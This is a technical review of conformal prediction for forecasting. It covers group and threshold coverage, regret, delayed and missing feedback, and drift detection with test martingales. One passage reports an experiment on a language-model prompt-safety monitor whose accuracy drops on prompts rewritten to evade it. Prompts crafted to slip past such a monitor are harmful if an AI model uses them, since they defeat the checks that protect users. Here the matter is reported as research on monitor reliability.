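The demand becomes reasonable once the user names the groups. If the groups don't overlap, the user can run split conformal prediction separately in each group. For example, an operator with 1,000 past days, 100 of them stormy, sets the stormy-day interval using the 91st smallest of the 100 stormy-day errors. Coverage on stormy days is then at least 90%, as long as stormy days are exchangeable with one another. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases.

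Vovk tested split conformal prediction on 4,601 legitimate and spam messages, with a permitted miss rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the ordinary method missed the true label for 3.6% of the legitimate messages and 9.1% of the spam. Calibrating separately for each label brought the rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. The prediction sets became only slightly less informative, as the share containing both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

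Groups often overlap, though, and a stormy Sunday belongs to at least two. Barber and colleagues calibrate on each group and use the widest of the resulting intervals, which protects every group but can leave the intervals too wide. How wide depends on the richness of the collection of groups, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the dimension is small compared with the number of cases in the smallest group, the intervals are nearly as narrow as the best ones of the same form. If it is more than about twice the number of past cases, the user is left with the crude solution of raising overall coverage to 99%.

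These methods assume exchangeable data. Bastani and colleagues developed an online method that does not need this assumption. It allows overlapping groups and also checks coverage at each threshold q it uses. The method sorts thresholds into narrow bands, records how often its sets have covered the outcome for each pair of band and group, and uses these records to choose the next threshold. Coverage approaches 90% for every pair, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, provided that the scores are not too concentrated on single values. The useless forecaster's coverage is not 90% at either of its thresholds.

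If n forecasts fall in a given pair, the error is on the order of 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about as good as possible, because chance alone would cause deviations of that size even if each forecast had exactly a 90% chance of success. An earlier algorithm by Gupta and colleagues had a bound on the order of √T/n, where T is the total number of forecasts. For a pair with 400 of 10,000 forecasts, the earlier bound is 25 percentage points and the newer one is 5, ignoring constants.

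The guarantee is still weak for rare combinations. If a year has 36 stormy days divided among 20 threshold bands, each band gets about two, which is too few to say anything useful about coverage. A user who adds more groups gets more guarantees, but each takes longer to become informative. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) develops the same kind of guarantee for users who calibrate once and receive no feedback afterwards.

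### Why low regret does not imply coverage

Many online methods come with a second type of guarantee, which limits their regret. It uses the pinball loss, a penalty for the distance between the interval's reach q and the error s that actually occurred. For a 90% target, the loss is

0.9(s − q) if s ≥ q, and 0.1(q − s) if s < q.

If the operator's interval reaches 96 megawatts, an error of 40 gives a loss of 5.6 and an error of 130 gives a loss of 30.6. This loss is useful here because the constant q that minimizes its average is the 90% quantile of the errors. Regret is a forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best constant q, chosen with hindsight.

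The useless forecaster has very high regret. Even if we replace its infinite intervals with ones that reach 500 megawatts, its average loss on the operator's normal errors is about 45, compared with 7 for a constant 96. But low regret does not guarantee that a method has roughly the right coverage.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that this is false. In their counterexample, adapted to the operator, the errors alternate between 50 and 100 megawatts, and the forecaster's intervals reach 49 and 99. Each interval falls 1 megawatt short, for a loss of 0.9. The best constant is 100, which has a loss of 5 every other day and 0 on the days between, or 2.5 on average. The forecaster's average loss is lower, so its regret is negative, but its coverage is 0%.

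The comparison favors the forecaster because its intervals can vary with the outcomes, while the constant is fixed. If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the forecaster sees no inputs, its intervals cannot anticipate the outcomes. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret implies coverage in this case. With inputs, low regret no longer guarantees coverage, even without drift. For example, if the operator's errors are 50 on calm days and 100 on stormy ones, in random order, a forecaster that knows the weather can again have low regret without correct coverage.

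(It is not obvious that the operator should mind. An interval that falls 1 megawatt short every day is more useful than most intervals with perfect coverage. Pinball loss takes the size of a miss into account, whereas coverage only counts misses.)

Swap regret is a stronger form of regret that compares the forecaster with every rule that replaces each threshold with another, such as "whenever the forecast used 49, use 50 instead". In the example, that swap lowers the loss by 0.9 on each such day, so the swap regret is large. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret does imply approximately correct coverage at each threshold, and that correct coverage at each threshold implies low swap regret. When swap regret is also measured within each group, keeping it low corresponds to Bastani and colleagues' guarantee for every pair of threshold and group.

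Both directions hold only if the scores behind each threshold are reasonably spread out. Suppose every error is 50 and the forecaster can only choose multiples of 4. A threshold of 52 has the lowest loss, so swapping it for another threshold brings no improvement, but it covers 100% of outcomes.

ACI's coverage guarantee follows from α_t staying within a fixed range, not from regret. Ramalingam and colleagues extend this argument to groups. Their method keeps one number per group and adds the numbers for all the groups a day belongs to. If the numbers are 100 for all days, 60 for stormy days and −10 for Sundays, the interval on a stormy Sunday reaches 150 megawatts. With a step size of 15, a miss on that day raises each number by 13.5, and a success lowers each by 1.5.

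The coverage error in a group is at most the largest of these numbers divided by the step size and the group's number of days. Ramalingam and colleagues prove only that the numbers grow no faster than √T. That is enough to bring coverage to the target in a group with a fixed share of days, but not in one that becomes steadily rarer. In their experiments the numbers stayed small, and coverage approached the target faster than with the method of Bastani and colleagues. But the new method does not check coverage at each threshold, so a forecaster could cheat inside every group and still meet the guarantee.

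### The coverage of each forecast

Coverage averaged over groups and thresholds is still averaged over time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* proposes a stricter measure for independent data. For each forecast, it calculates how far the probability of coverage is from 90%, given all past data and any random draws the forecaster has made. It then adds up these distances, so a day at 100% cannot offset a day at 80%. The useless forecaster is 10 points off on nine days and 90 points off on the tenth, an average of 18 points.

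The paper also shows that if the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times in T forecasts, the smallest achievable total is of order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 forecasts, this averages 2 points per forecast, ignoring constants. Smooth drift adds a term, K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K is the sum of the largest gaps between successive cumulative distributions of the scores. For K = 1, this term adds about 5 points per forecast.

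The method that attains these rates keeps its threshold fixed within each round, makes each round three times as long as the last, and returns to short rounds when a detector finds too many or too few misses. The theory applies to very long records, because with the theorem's constants and a 90% target, the detector cannot respond to any change in the first 17,000 forecasts, even if every interval misses. A practical version needs a much more sensitive detector, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

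### What worst-case control costs on stable data

Gui and colleagues use the same measure to ask what a forecaster gives up on stable data to get long-run coverage on every sequence. They require the miss rate after any number of forecasts T to be within κT^(−β) of the target, where κ is a constant, so the number of misses must stay within κT^(1−β) of its ideal value. A larger β means tighter control. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1, because its number of misses always stays within a fixed distance of the ideal.

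Each method is compared with an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution and has exactly 90% coverage every time. The measure is the expected number of forecasts on which one of the two covers the outcome and the other misses it. For split conformal prediction, this number is of order √T because the method has to learn the right quantile from data, and no method can avoid this. With the constraint, the lowest achievable number is of order T^β if β is above 1/2, and √T otherwise.

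The change comes at 1/2 because the ideal forecaster's number of misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation that grows like √T. In 10,000 forecasts, the ideal forecaster has 1,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If the permitted range grows at least as fast as √T, the ideal forecaster seldom leaves it, and enforcement is rarely needed. If the range grows more slowly, even the ideal forecaster would repeatedly reach its limits, and the method would have to give intervals known to be wrong to bring the count back.

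The table shows the orders of magnitude for T = 10,000, with κ = 1 and all other constants ignored. The last column is for ACI applied directly to the width, with step sizes that shrink as fast as the same constraint allows. Its entries are of order T^((1+β)/2).

| β | Permitted deviation in the count of misses | Best achievable cost | Cost of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
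| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 3,981 | 6,310 |

The results of a simulation with 250,000 forecasts matched the theory. At β = 0.3, the constraint had almost no effect on split conformal prediction. ACI had the higher cost at all three values of β tested.

In these results, tighter control of the long-run average makes the individual forecasts worse, which suggests that β = 1/2 is a sensible choice. But the measure ignores width. Gui and colleagues' own method achieves the best possible score, yet whenever it overrides split conformal prediction, it outputs an infinite interval or an empty set, just as the useless forecaster does. They leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while satisfying the constraint.

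### Guarantees at any moment, and the first forecast after a break

An operator who recalibrates every day and may act on any day's interval needs a guarantee that holds on all days at once. Ordinary split conformal prediction does not provide this, even on stable data. With 500 past errors and a 90% target, there is a 48% chance that the operator's calibration set gives intervals with a true miss rate above 10%, according to *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026).

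A safety margin reduces this risk. If the operator wants to be 90% sure that the true miss rate is at most 10%, a formula that Duchi published in 2025 allows 32 misses among the 500 past errors instead of about 50. This widens the interval from 96 to roughly 108 megawatts on either side. This guarantee applies only to a single calibration set of fixed size. If the operator keeps recalibrating as errors accumulate, the true miss rate will exceed 10% infinitely often.

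Hultberg and colleagues derive a larger margin that works for every size of calibration set at once. With 500 errors it allows 26 misses, for an interval of about 113 megawatts, and with fewer than 53 errors the interval is infinite. The margin shrinks like √(log log n / n), and they prove that no margin of this type can shrink faster and remain valid. An extra 5 megawatts seems modest for a guarantee that holds under constant checking. However, the result requires independent data from one distribution, or a shift whose likelihood ratio the user knows exactly.

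Without such knowledge, nobody can guarantee coverage for the first forecast after a break. The forecaster has to publish the interval before the outcome arrives. If the distribution changes at that moment and neither the past data nor the current inputs give any sign of it, the forecaster will publish the same interval as if nothing had changed. If that interval is finite, the new distribution can put almost all its probability outside it, however wide it is. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, states a theorem that for any method with finite intervals, some change makes the probability of a miss arbitrarily close to 100%. Adapting faster doesn't help, because there is nothing to adapt to yet. A guarantee requires either an infinite interval or an assumption that limits how large the change can be.

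A guarantee for the average remains possible, because one failure among many forecasts changes an average only slightly. Each interval has a true probability of a miss, given everything known when the forecaster issued it. Fang's method keeps the running average of these probabilities below 10% on all days at once, with high confidence and under any drift. It is a version of ACI that counts more misses than have occurred. It adds one margin in case luck has made the intervals look more reliable than they are, and another for the misses that will follow the next break before the method can react.

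A method must build up the reserve before it gives its first finite interval. If a break on day 5 makes a miss certain, the average miss probability over the first five days is at least 20%, while a 90% target allows only 10%. Any method with this guarantee must therefore, with high probability, give infinite intervals on the first nine days. With 95% confidence and the margin that adapts to how rare misses are, Fang's own method cannot give a finite interval before about the 150th forecast.

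Fang also controls the average over a recent window, which is closer to what an operator wants to know after a year of use. The extra width eventually disappears if the window grows quickly enough with the record, but it remains if the window has a fixed length, such as the last 30 days.

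## What changes when forecasts reach far ahead and outcomes arrive late?

Most of the examples so far concern the next outcome, such as tomorrow's demand. But an operator who schedules maintenance needs a demand forecast a week ahead, and a shop that orders stock may need sales forecasts for each of the next twelve months. Longer-range forecasts have larger errors, and the errors of successive forecasts are related because the forecasts span overlapping periods. Nobody can check whether an interval contained the outcome until its horizon has passed.

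Suppose 80% of any surprise in demand carries over to the next day, and the grid operator's model is as good as the data allow. The error of a one-day forecast is just tomorrow's surprise, while the error of a seven-day forecast combines what is left of seven surprises. If the 90% interval for tomorrow extends 96 megawatts on either side of the forecast, the interval for a week ahead must extend 156. An operator who used 96 megawatts for both would cover only 69% of the week-ahead outcomes.

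Seven-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share six of their seven daily surprises, so their errors have a correlation of 0.78. Wang and Hyndman (2024) prove more generally in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* that the error of the best possible h-step forecast depends only on the surprises in those h steps. This holds exactly if the series depends linearly on its own past and approximately if it does not.

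### A separate interval for each horizon

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each horizon on its own errors. From each month in the record, the user forecasts the next twelve months and enters the errors in a table with one column per horizon. The usual quantile of the twelfth column gives the interval for twelve months ahead.

Known outcomes accumulate slowly for long-range forecasts. Ten years of monthly data contain at most 108 twelve-month forecasts with known outcomes, and only nine of those don't overlap. Dependence does little harm in a stable series if the record is long, but nine separate years is a short record. Wang and Hyndman describe multi-step versions of split conformal prediction, decaying weights and adaptive conformal inference (ACI), but prove no coverage guarantee for any of the three.

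### Covering the whole path

A shop that orders a year's stock at once may want demand in all twelve months to fall inside the forecast intervals. Twelve separate 90% intervals do not guarantee this. If the misses were independent, all twelve would contain the actual demand only 28% of the time.

A standard correction divides the allowed miss rate α equally among the twelve horizons. The chance of at least one miss is no larger than the sum of the twelve separate chances, so a miss rate of 0.1/12 at each horizon keeps that chance at or below 10%. Each interval then needs 99.2% coverage, which takes at least 119 past errors at that horizon if the interval is to be finite. For a single monthly series, the 119th twelve-month error arrives almost eleven years after the first forecast. With normal errors, the intervals are also 60% wider than ordinary 90% intervals.

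The correction makes the intervals barely wider than necessary if the misses are independent, since each horizon would need 99.1% coverage anyway. The intervals become much too wide if the errors rise and fall together, as errors from the same starting month often do. In the extreme case where all twelve intervals contain their outcomes or miss them together, ordinary 90% intervals would be enough.

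A user with many series can treat each whole series as one case, as Stankeviciute and colleagues proposed in 2021. A retailer with 119 comparable shops then has 119 errors for twelve-month forecasts after one year, and overlap within a series no longer matters. The guarantee now requires the new series to be exchangeable with the old ones. Shops might be exchangeable within the same year, but the retailer uses last year's errors to calibrate this year's forecasts, and a recession would affect every shop at once.

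With whole series, the user can also get joint coverage in a less wasteful way. The user divides the error at each horizon by a typical size for that horizon, fixed beforehand, and scores each series by its largest scaled error over the path. One quantile of these scores then sets the intervals for the entire path, and a 90% target needs only nine series.

### Using the pattern in past errors

Other methods make fuller use of a single series. Xu and Xie introduced ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) in 2021. The method trains many models on random resamples of the data. For each past case, it averages the predictions of the models that did not train on that case and records the error. Every case can therefore be used for both training and calibration. As outcomes arrive, new errors replace the oldest ones. In theory, the intervals have approximately the intended coverage in long records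 if the errors are stationary and their dependence fades quickly.

Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI), from the same two researchers in 2023, uses quantile regression to predict the next error's percentiles from the latest errors. After three large positive errors, the interval can shift upwards as well as widen. For a 90% target, the method compares pairs of percentiles 90 points apart, such as the 2nd and the 92nd, and uses the pair that gives the narrowest interval. Its guarantee also holds only in the limit and depends on how well the regression learns the percentiles.

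Wang and Hyndman's autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP) combines error forecasts with online correction, extending the PID controller described earlier to several horizons. It forecasts the coming error by averaging two simple models. One uses past errors at the same horizon, and the other uses predicted errors at shorter horizons from the same starting point. The method adjusts the two ends of the interval separately. The controller keeps widening the interval when misses accumulate, so long-run coverage at each horizon reaches at least the target even if the error forecasts are poor, though this is not guaranteed for whole paths.

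### Two benchmarks with different winners

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compares eight kinds of interval on more than 3,000 monthly series of fashion, restaurant, electronics and entertainment sales from several countries. Every method used AutoARIMA, which automatically selects a classical model of how a series depends on its own past. The forecasts reached twelve months ahead, the target coverage was 90%, and all tuning constants kept their default values.

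Sabashvili ranked the methods by the Winkler score, for which lower is better. With a 90% coverage target, the score is the interval's width, plus 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint if the outcome falls outside the interval.

| Method | Reached 90% coverage | Final rank by Winkler score |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, calibrated per horizon | Yes | 1 |
| ARIMA's own intervals | Yes | 2 |
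| ACI | Yes | 3 |
| AcMCP | Yes | Below the top three |
| Whole series as units, α divided among horizons | Yes | Below the top three |
| Conformal option built into the forecasting library | No | |
| EnbPI | No | |
| SPCI | No (lowest coverage) | |

In the first comparison, the top three did not differ significantly. The order in the table emerged only when Sabashvili added more series, which put ARIMA's own intervals, which assume normal errors, above ACI. One possible reason is that ACI had few observations to adjust to. If its step size were 0.005 and one monthly forecast in five missed, α_t would fall only from 0.10 to 0.04 in ten years.

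The methods ranked differently in Wang and Hyndman's test on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. They forecast daily demand one to seven days ahead, using a regression on temperature and working days, with 100 past errors for calibration. From September 2014, split conformal prediction, decaying weights and ACI all fell below the 90% coverage target in many 100-day windows. AcMCP's overall coverage stayed close to the target at most horizons. At seven days, its intervals were 22% narrower than those of the same controller with a standard method for forecasting the errors, though part of AcMCP's advantage disappeared in comparison with an ACI-type method whose step size was tuned on the test data. The regression's own intervals covered more than the target and were far wider than the others up to four days ahead.

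SPCI fell short in both studies, even though they used different implementations. This is a reason to be wary of it on short records. With 100 past errors, only about five exceed the 95th percentile, too few to learn how that percentile depends on recent errors. The studies show no similarly consistent result for ACI, AcMCP or a model's own intervals.

The sales benchmark supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that simple calibration per horizon is hard to beat for ARIMA forecasts of monthly sales. ARIMA supplies a formula for how its errors grow with the horizon, which many machine-learning models lack. Sabashvili also averaged coverage over all twelve horizons, so excess coverage at one month could hide a shortfall at twelve. The method that treats each series as a unit aims to cover whole paths, which requires wider intervals, and scoring months individually penalizes that extra width. The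 final comparison used ranks, so it does not show whether ACI lost by 1% or by 30%.

The software may matter too. Sabashvili ran ARIMA's own intervals, EnbPI and SPCI in one forecasting library and the split, ACI and AcMCP intervals in another, and the two libraries' versions of AutoARIMA may produce different forecasts. Small differences in the forecasts can decide a comparison. An earlier version of *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* centred its new method's intervals on the previous hour's value and ACI's on the value from 24 hours earlier. It reported that the new intervals were 28% narrower than ACI's for household electricity demand and 42% narrower for hourly temperature. With the same centre for both methods, the differences were 0.0% and 0.9%.

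### Models trained on other series

A time-series model pretrained on a large collection of series can forecast a new one without further training. This suits conformal prediction, because almost the whole record can go to calibration. In a monthly series of 66 values, for example, training on 80% of the values leaves 13 for calibration, and a 90% interval must then reach as far as the largest of the 13 errors. A pretrained model that uses 32 values as context leaves 34 for calibration.

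Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, tested this idea by comparing Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and the much smaller Lag-Llama with naive forecasts, boosted trees and an ensemble of statistical models. The data were one long hourly electricity series, 100 series at daily and weekly frequency, and 1,428 monthly series, none of which the pretrained models had seen. With little data, the pretrained models gave more reliable conformal intervals, mainly because their forecasts were more accurate. The advantage grew as the series got shorter.

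The test provides little evidence about distant horizons, because Achour and colleagues used the same interval width for every step of a forecast. Such an interval is likely to contain the outcome too often at the first step and too rarely at the last. They also recalibrated the pretrained models on a rolling basis but gave the trees and the statistical ensemble one fixed split, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from this difference in calibration.

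Newer pretrained models produce their own intervals. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares Amazon's later model with others that can output extreme percentiles, on three public collections of forecasting tasks. Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons of interval score or coverage error. This is good evidence that its intervals are a strong starting point, but they carry no guarantee and may have the wrong coverage on a particular series. A user with past errors from that series can adjust them, for instance with the quantile-based score of Romano and colleagues.

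### When outcomes arrive late

ACI needs to know whether the last interval held before it sets the next one. A twelve-month forecast withholds that answer for a year. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which each level α_t starts from the level τ steps earlier, the latest one whose result is known:

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

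With monthly data and τ = 12, the level for next January depends only on past Januaries. The method is then equivalent to twelve separate copies of ACI, each updated once a year. The worst-case bound applies to each copy separately, so the overall bound is twelve times as large. For a 90% target and γ = 0.005, the miss rate over T forecasts is within 2,172/T of the target instead of 181/T. With daily forecasts and a twelve-day delay, that bound would take almost 600 years to fall to one percentage point.

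A different update avoids most of this loss. Wang and Hyndman keep one running threshold per horizon and adjust it whenever an outcome arrives, no matter which forecast it belongs to. Once the threshold is large enough to cover every outcome, only the forecasts already issued can still miss, and there are fewer than h of them. The delay therefore only adds h/n to the bound after n forecasts. If the operator's errors never exceed 500 megawatts and η is 15, a twelve-day delay raises the bound from 34/n to 45/n. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a similar limit for a running level, which can exceed 1 by at most Dγα when the maximum delay is D.

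Even an added h/n matters for slow series. After 60 monthly forecasts at a twelve-month horizon, h/n alone is 20 percentage points for each end of the interval. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) lets the user choose a separate target and step size for each horizon, so a user could accept more misses at long horizons in return for narrower intervals.

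El Halabi and Brandt also simulated delays of up to 40 steps. When the errors were independent, delay made no difference, because old errors were as informative as new ones. When each error resembled the last, the effect of delay depended on the memory of the series, which is the time its correlation takes to fall to 37%. With delays shorter than the memory, ACI could use this resemblance to get better interval scores than with independent errors. Most of this advantage was gone once the delay reached the memory. In the operator's example, the memory is about 4.5 days, so a seven-day forecast is already beyond it.

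After a sudden break, delay usually made coverage fall further, but it did not always slow recovery. When the standard deviation of the errors doubled, coverage over the last 100 steps took 136 steps to return to 89% with immediate feedback and 223 with a 40-step delay. When it rose eightfold, recovery took 132 steps with immediate feedback and 143 with the delay. However, El Halabi and Brandt chose the best step size for each delay in hindsight, and a forecaster who has to fix it in advance may do worse.

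Dividing errors by current volatility, which helped ACI so much on stock prices, can also fail when the delay is long. In simulations where calm and turbulent periods alternated slowly, it improved the intervals only while the delay was shorter than the memory of the volatility. At a delay of 100 steps, about equal to that memory, it made them worse. The method used the true volatility on the day of the forecast, but the right interval width depends on the volatility on the day of the outcome.

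### When outcomes are missing or cost money

Some outcomes never reach the forecaster. A clinic may have staff to follow up only a few patients at a time, so it never learns the other patients' outcomes. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) assumes that a forecaster can track at most K unresolved forecasts. Its method chooses at random which forecasts to follow. If it follows one in five, each outcome it sees counts five times in the update, to make up for the four it did not see.

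The long-run guarantee still holds, but for the expected miss rate over the random draws. With delays of up to twelve steps and 10,000 forecasts, delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the bound if the forecaster can track every pending forecast. If it can track only K at a time, delay adds 22 points when K is 1, 3 points when K is 4 and 1.8 points when K is 7, so a modest capacity recovers most of the guarantee.

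In other settings the forecaster learns the true outcome only if the prediction set contains it. Suppose a system shows a user a short list of answers, and the user either picks the right one or reports that it is missing. Quantile tracking can run unchanged on this feedback, because it uses only whether the set contained the true outcome. But after a miss, the feedback doesn't show how much larger the set should have been.

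*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method that makes fuller use of the available information. It chooses at random among a fixed list of thresholds, favouring those that have done well. After a success, the method can work out how every threshold would have performed, and after a miss, it can infer that all stricter thresholds would have missed too. It allows the data to change in any way, even in response to its own choices.

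The guarantee limits only misses, and it favours sets that are too large. The method's loss adds a fixed penalty for a miss, while the penalty for large sets shrinks as the planned number of forecasts grows. One threshold on the list always covers the outcome, so a method with low regret must eventually miss very rarely, not 10% of the time. The experiments partly reflect this. On 50,000 images with a changing scoring rule, the miss rate approached its 15% target, and the sets were larger than those from Bastani and colleagues' method, which uses every label. On aircraft-noise data with a shift in the inputs, coverage was above the target and the intervals were wide.

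*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers an even harder case, in which the forecaster never finds out whether any published set was right. At each step it can either publish a set or request the true label. The method requests labels at random and uses each one to score all M candidate thresholds. Over T steps, it requests a share T^(−1/3) of the labels. Its expected coverage, counting each step with a label request as a miss, is at least β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where β is a level the user chooses.

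With 8,000 steps and six thresholds, the method requests 5% of the labels and guarantees coverage no lower than 18 percentage points below β. With a million steps, it requests 1% of the labels, and the guarantee is less than 4 points below β. Halving this gap takes eight times as many steps, whereas ACI with full feedback needs twice as many to halve its bound.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. They had trained the classifier on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. On the rewritten prompts, with β at 75% and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72% and the sets averaged three of the 14 classes. ACI gave smaller sets at the same coverage, but the margin was fairly small given that ACI used every label and the new method used about one in twenty. The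 guarantee assumes that the whole sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, which would not be true if users rewrote their prompts after seeing what the monitor let through.

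## Can a deployed system tell when its intervals have stopped working?

Online correction can hide a failing model. If the grid operator's forecasts get worse, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) widens the intervals until about 90% of outcomes fall inside them again, so the miss rate looks normal. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models that answer from retrieved documents, makes the same point about online conformal prediction in general. To notice that the forecasts have worsened, the operator has to check something the correction doesn't affect, such as the inputs, the raw errors, or how often an interval of the original width would have missed.

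Checking the inputs can show, without any outcomes, that this summer's weather differs from that of past summers. Checking the errors can show that they are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Only checking the misses shows whether coverage has fallen enough to matter, because the data can shift without much loss of coverage. The shift detectors in Lee's COVID-19 study flagged all eight tasks, including one that lost almost no coverage. If the operator's errors shrink, exchangeability fails but coverage rises.

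### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales, which Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced in 2003, test exchangeability one case at a time. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) describes them as the capital of a gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and makes one bet for each new case.

1. Before the case arrives, the gambler chooses a number ε between −2 and 2.
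2. The new score gets a conformal p-value, p = (number of larger scores + θ × number of equal scores)/n. The count covers all n scores so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = −1 the multiplier is 1.5 − p, so the gambler gains when the new error is large compared with the old ones. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the newest score is equally likely to have any rank and its rank is independent of the order of the earlier scores. The average multiplier is then 1 for every ε, and no betting strategy makes money on average.

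The table starts from the operator's 19 past errors and adds the five daily errors from the ACI example, in which the standard deviation doubles after day 1. It uses ε = −1 throughout and, for simplicity, θ = 1/2.

| Day | Error (MW) | Larger errors so far | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7, and one equal | 0.400 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 | 0.071 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
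| 3 | 170 | 0 | 0.023 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 0.283 | 1.22 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 155 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.44 | 4.06 |

A wealth of 4 is weak evidence against exchangeability. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the average final wealth cannot exceed 1, but it would if more than one gambler in twenty finished with at least 20. Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939. It lets the operator check the wealth every day without raising the risk of a false alarm. However, *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that the decision to stop may depend on the p-values but not on the raw data.

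With a long record of old errors, the same bet would take about 20 days to reach 20 after the standard deviation doubles. In those 20 days, an interval of the original width would miss about eight times instead of the permitted two.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested such bets on wine-quality ratings. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, ran the martingale over 1,000 other white wines, and then switched to red. They spread the wealth over ε = −1, 0 and 1 and set the alarm level at 100. With a random forest, the median delay over 1,000 runs was 70 red wines when the score was the signed error and 222 when it was the absolute error, presumably because the errors on red wine tended to have the same sign. The distance to the nearest wine in the training set gave the shortest median delay, 29 wines. That score does not use the ratings, so its alarm shows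 that the wines are different but not that the predictions are worse.

### Late shifts

A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes usually loses. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the typical wealth after a million stable cases was about 10 to the power −1,720. If the data shifted at that point, the wealth would have to recover from that loss before it could trigger an alarm. They therefore also used two older procedures. CUSUM measures how much the wealth has grown since its lowest earlier point, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the growth since every earlier point. Both react to late shifts but will eventually raise a false alarm. With the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold at one million, false alarms came after 1.1 million cases on average, and half came before 780,000.

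After the shift, new scores also join the pool of old ones, so large errors soon stop looking unusual and the wealth may stop growing. A fixed reference sample prevents this, but the p-values then all share that sample's sampling error and are no longer independent. One remedy is to reduce the wealth at every bet to allow for this error. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability of each rank given the ranks so far. For example, if five new errors have all exceeded all 19 reference errors, the next one does so with probability 6/25, not 1/20, even under exchangeability.

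The fee makes detection slower after a long quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reports that when the mean score moved by one standard deviation, the median delay of an existing fee-based method rose from 24 cases for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal cases. The paper's method splits the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different step and then starts betting. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. After 4,000 steps, that gambler's share is only about one part in 400,000, but exponential growth makes up for this fairly quickly.

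In a test where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the new method's median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older method. Some slowdown is unavoidable because any detector must become stricter over time to keep its chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the data change.

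### Tracking the misses

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift harms the model's performance. In one simulation, they let the class frequencies drift slowly, first in a range where the classifier's accuracy barely fell and then in a range where it fell substantially. Conformal test martingales behaved much the same in both cases.

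Their alternative tracks the average loss, which for prediction sets can be the miss rate. The user first uses held-out data to compute an upper confidence bound U on the miss rate under the old conditions. After each new outcome, the user computes a lower confidence bound L on the average miss rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Because the user checks repeatedly, Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method allows the new data to keep drifting, but it requires at least some of the outcomes.

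They tried this on an image classifier whose prediction sets had a 90% coverage target, using 1,000 images for calibration and another 1,000 for U. They then added artificial fog at three levels, and only the heaviest consistently reduced coverage by more than the 5-point tolerance.

A miss rate averaged over the whole deployment responds slowly to a break that follows a long period of normal coverage. If the operator's coverage drops from 90% to 59% after 1,000 normal days, the average miss rate takes 193 days to pass 15%. By then the intervals have missed 79 times since the break, instead of the 19 or so expected at 90% coverage. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test every day and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This version limits how often false alarms come on average, but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

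### Bad forecasts before the alarm

A long delay is tolerable if few forecasts go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a gambler bets directly on the misses and knows the new miss rate r. Each miss multiplies the gambler's wealth by r/0.1, and each success multiplies it by (1 − r)/0.9. The table gives the approximate time for the wealth to reach 20, starting from 1 at the shift.

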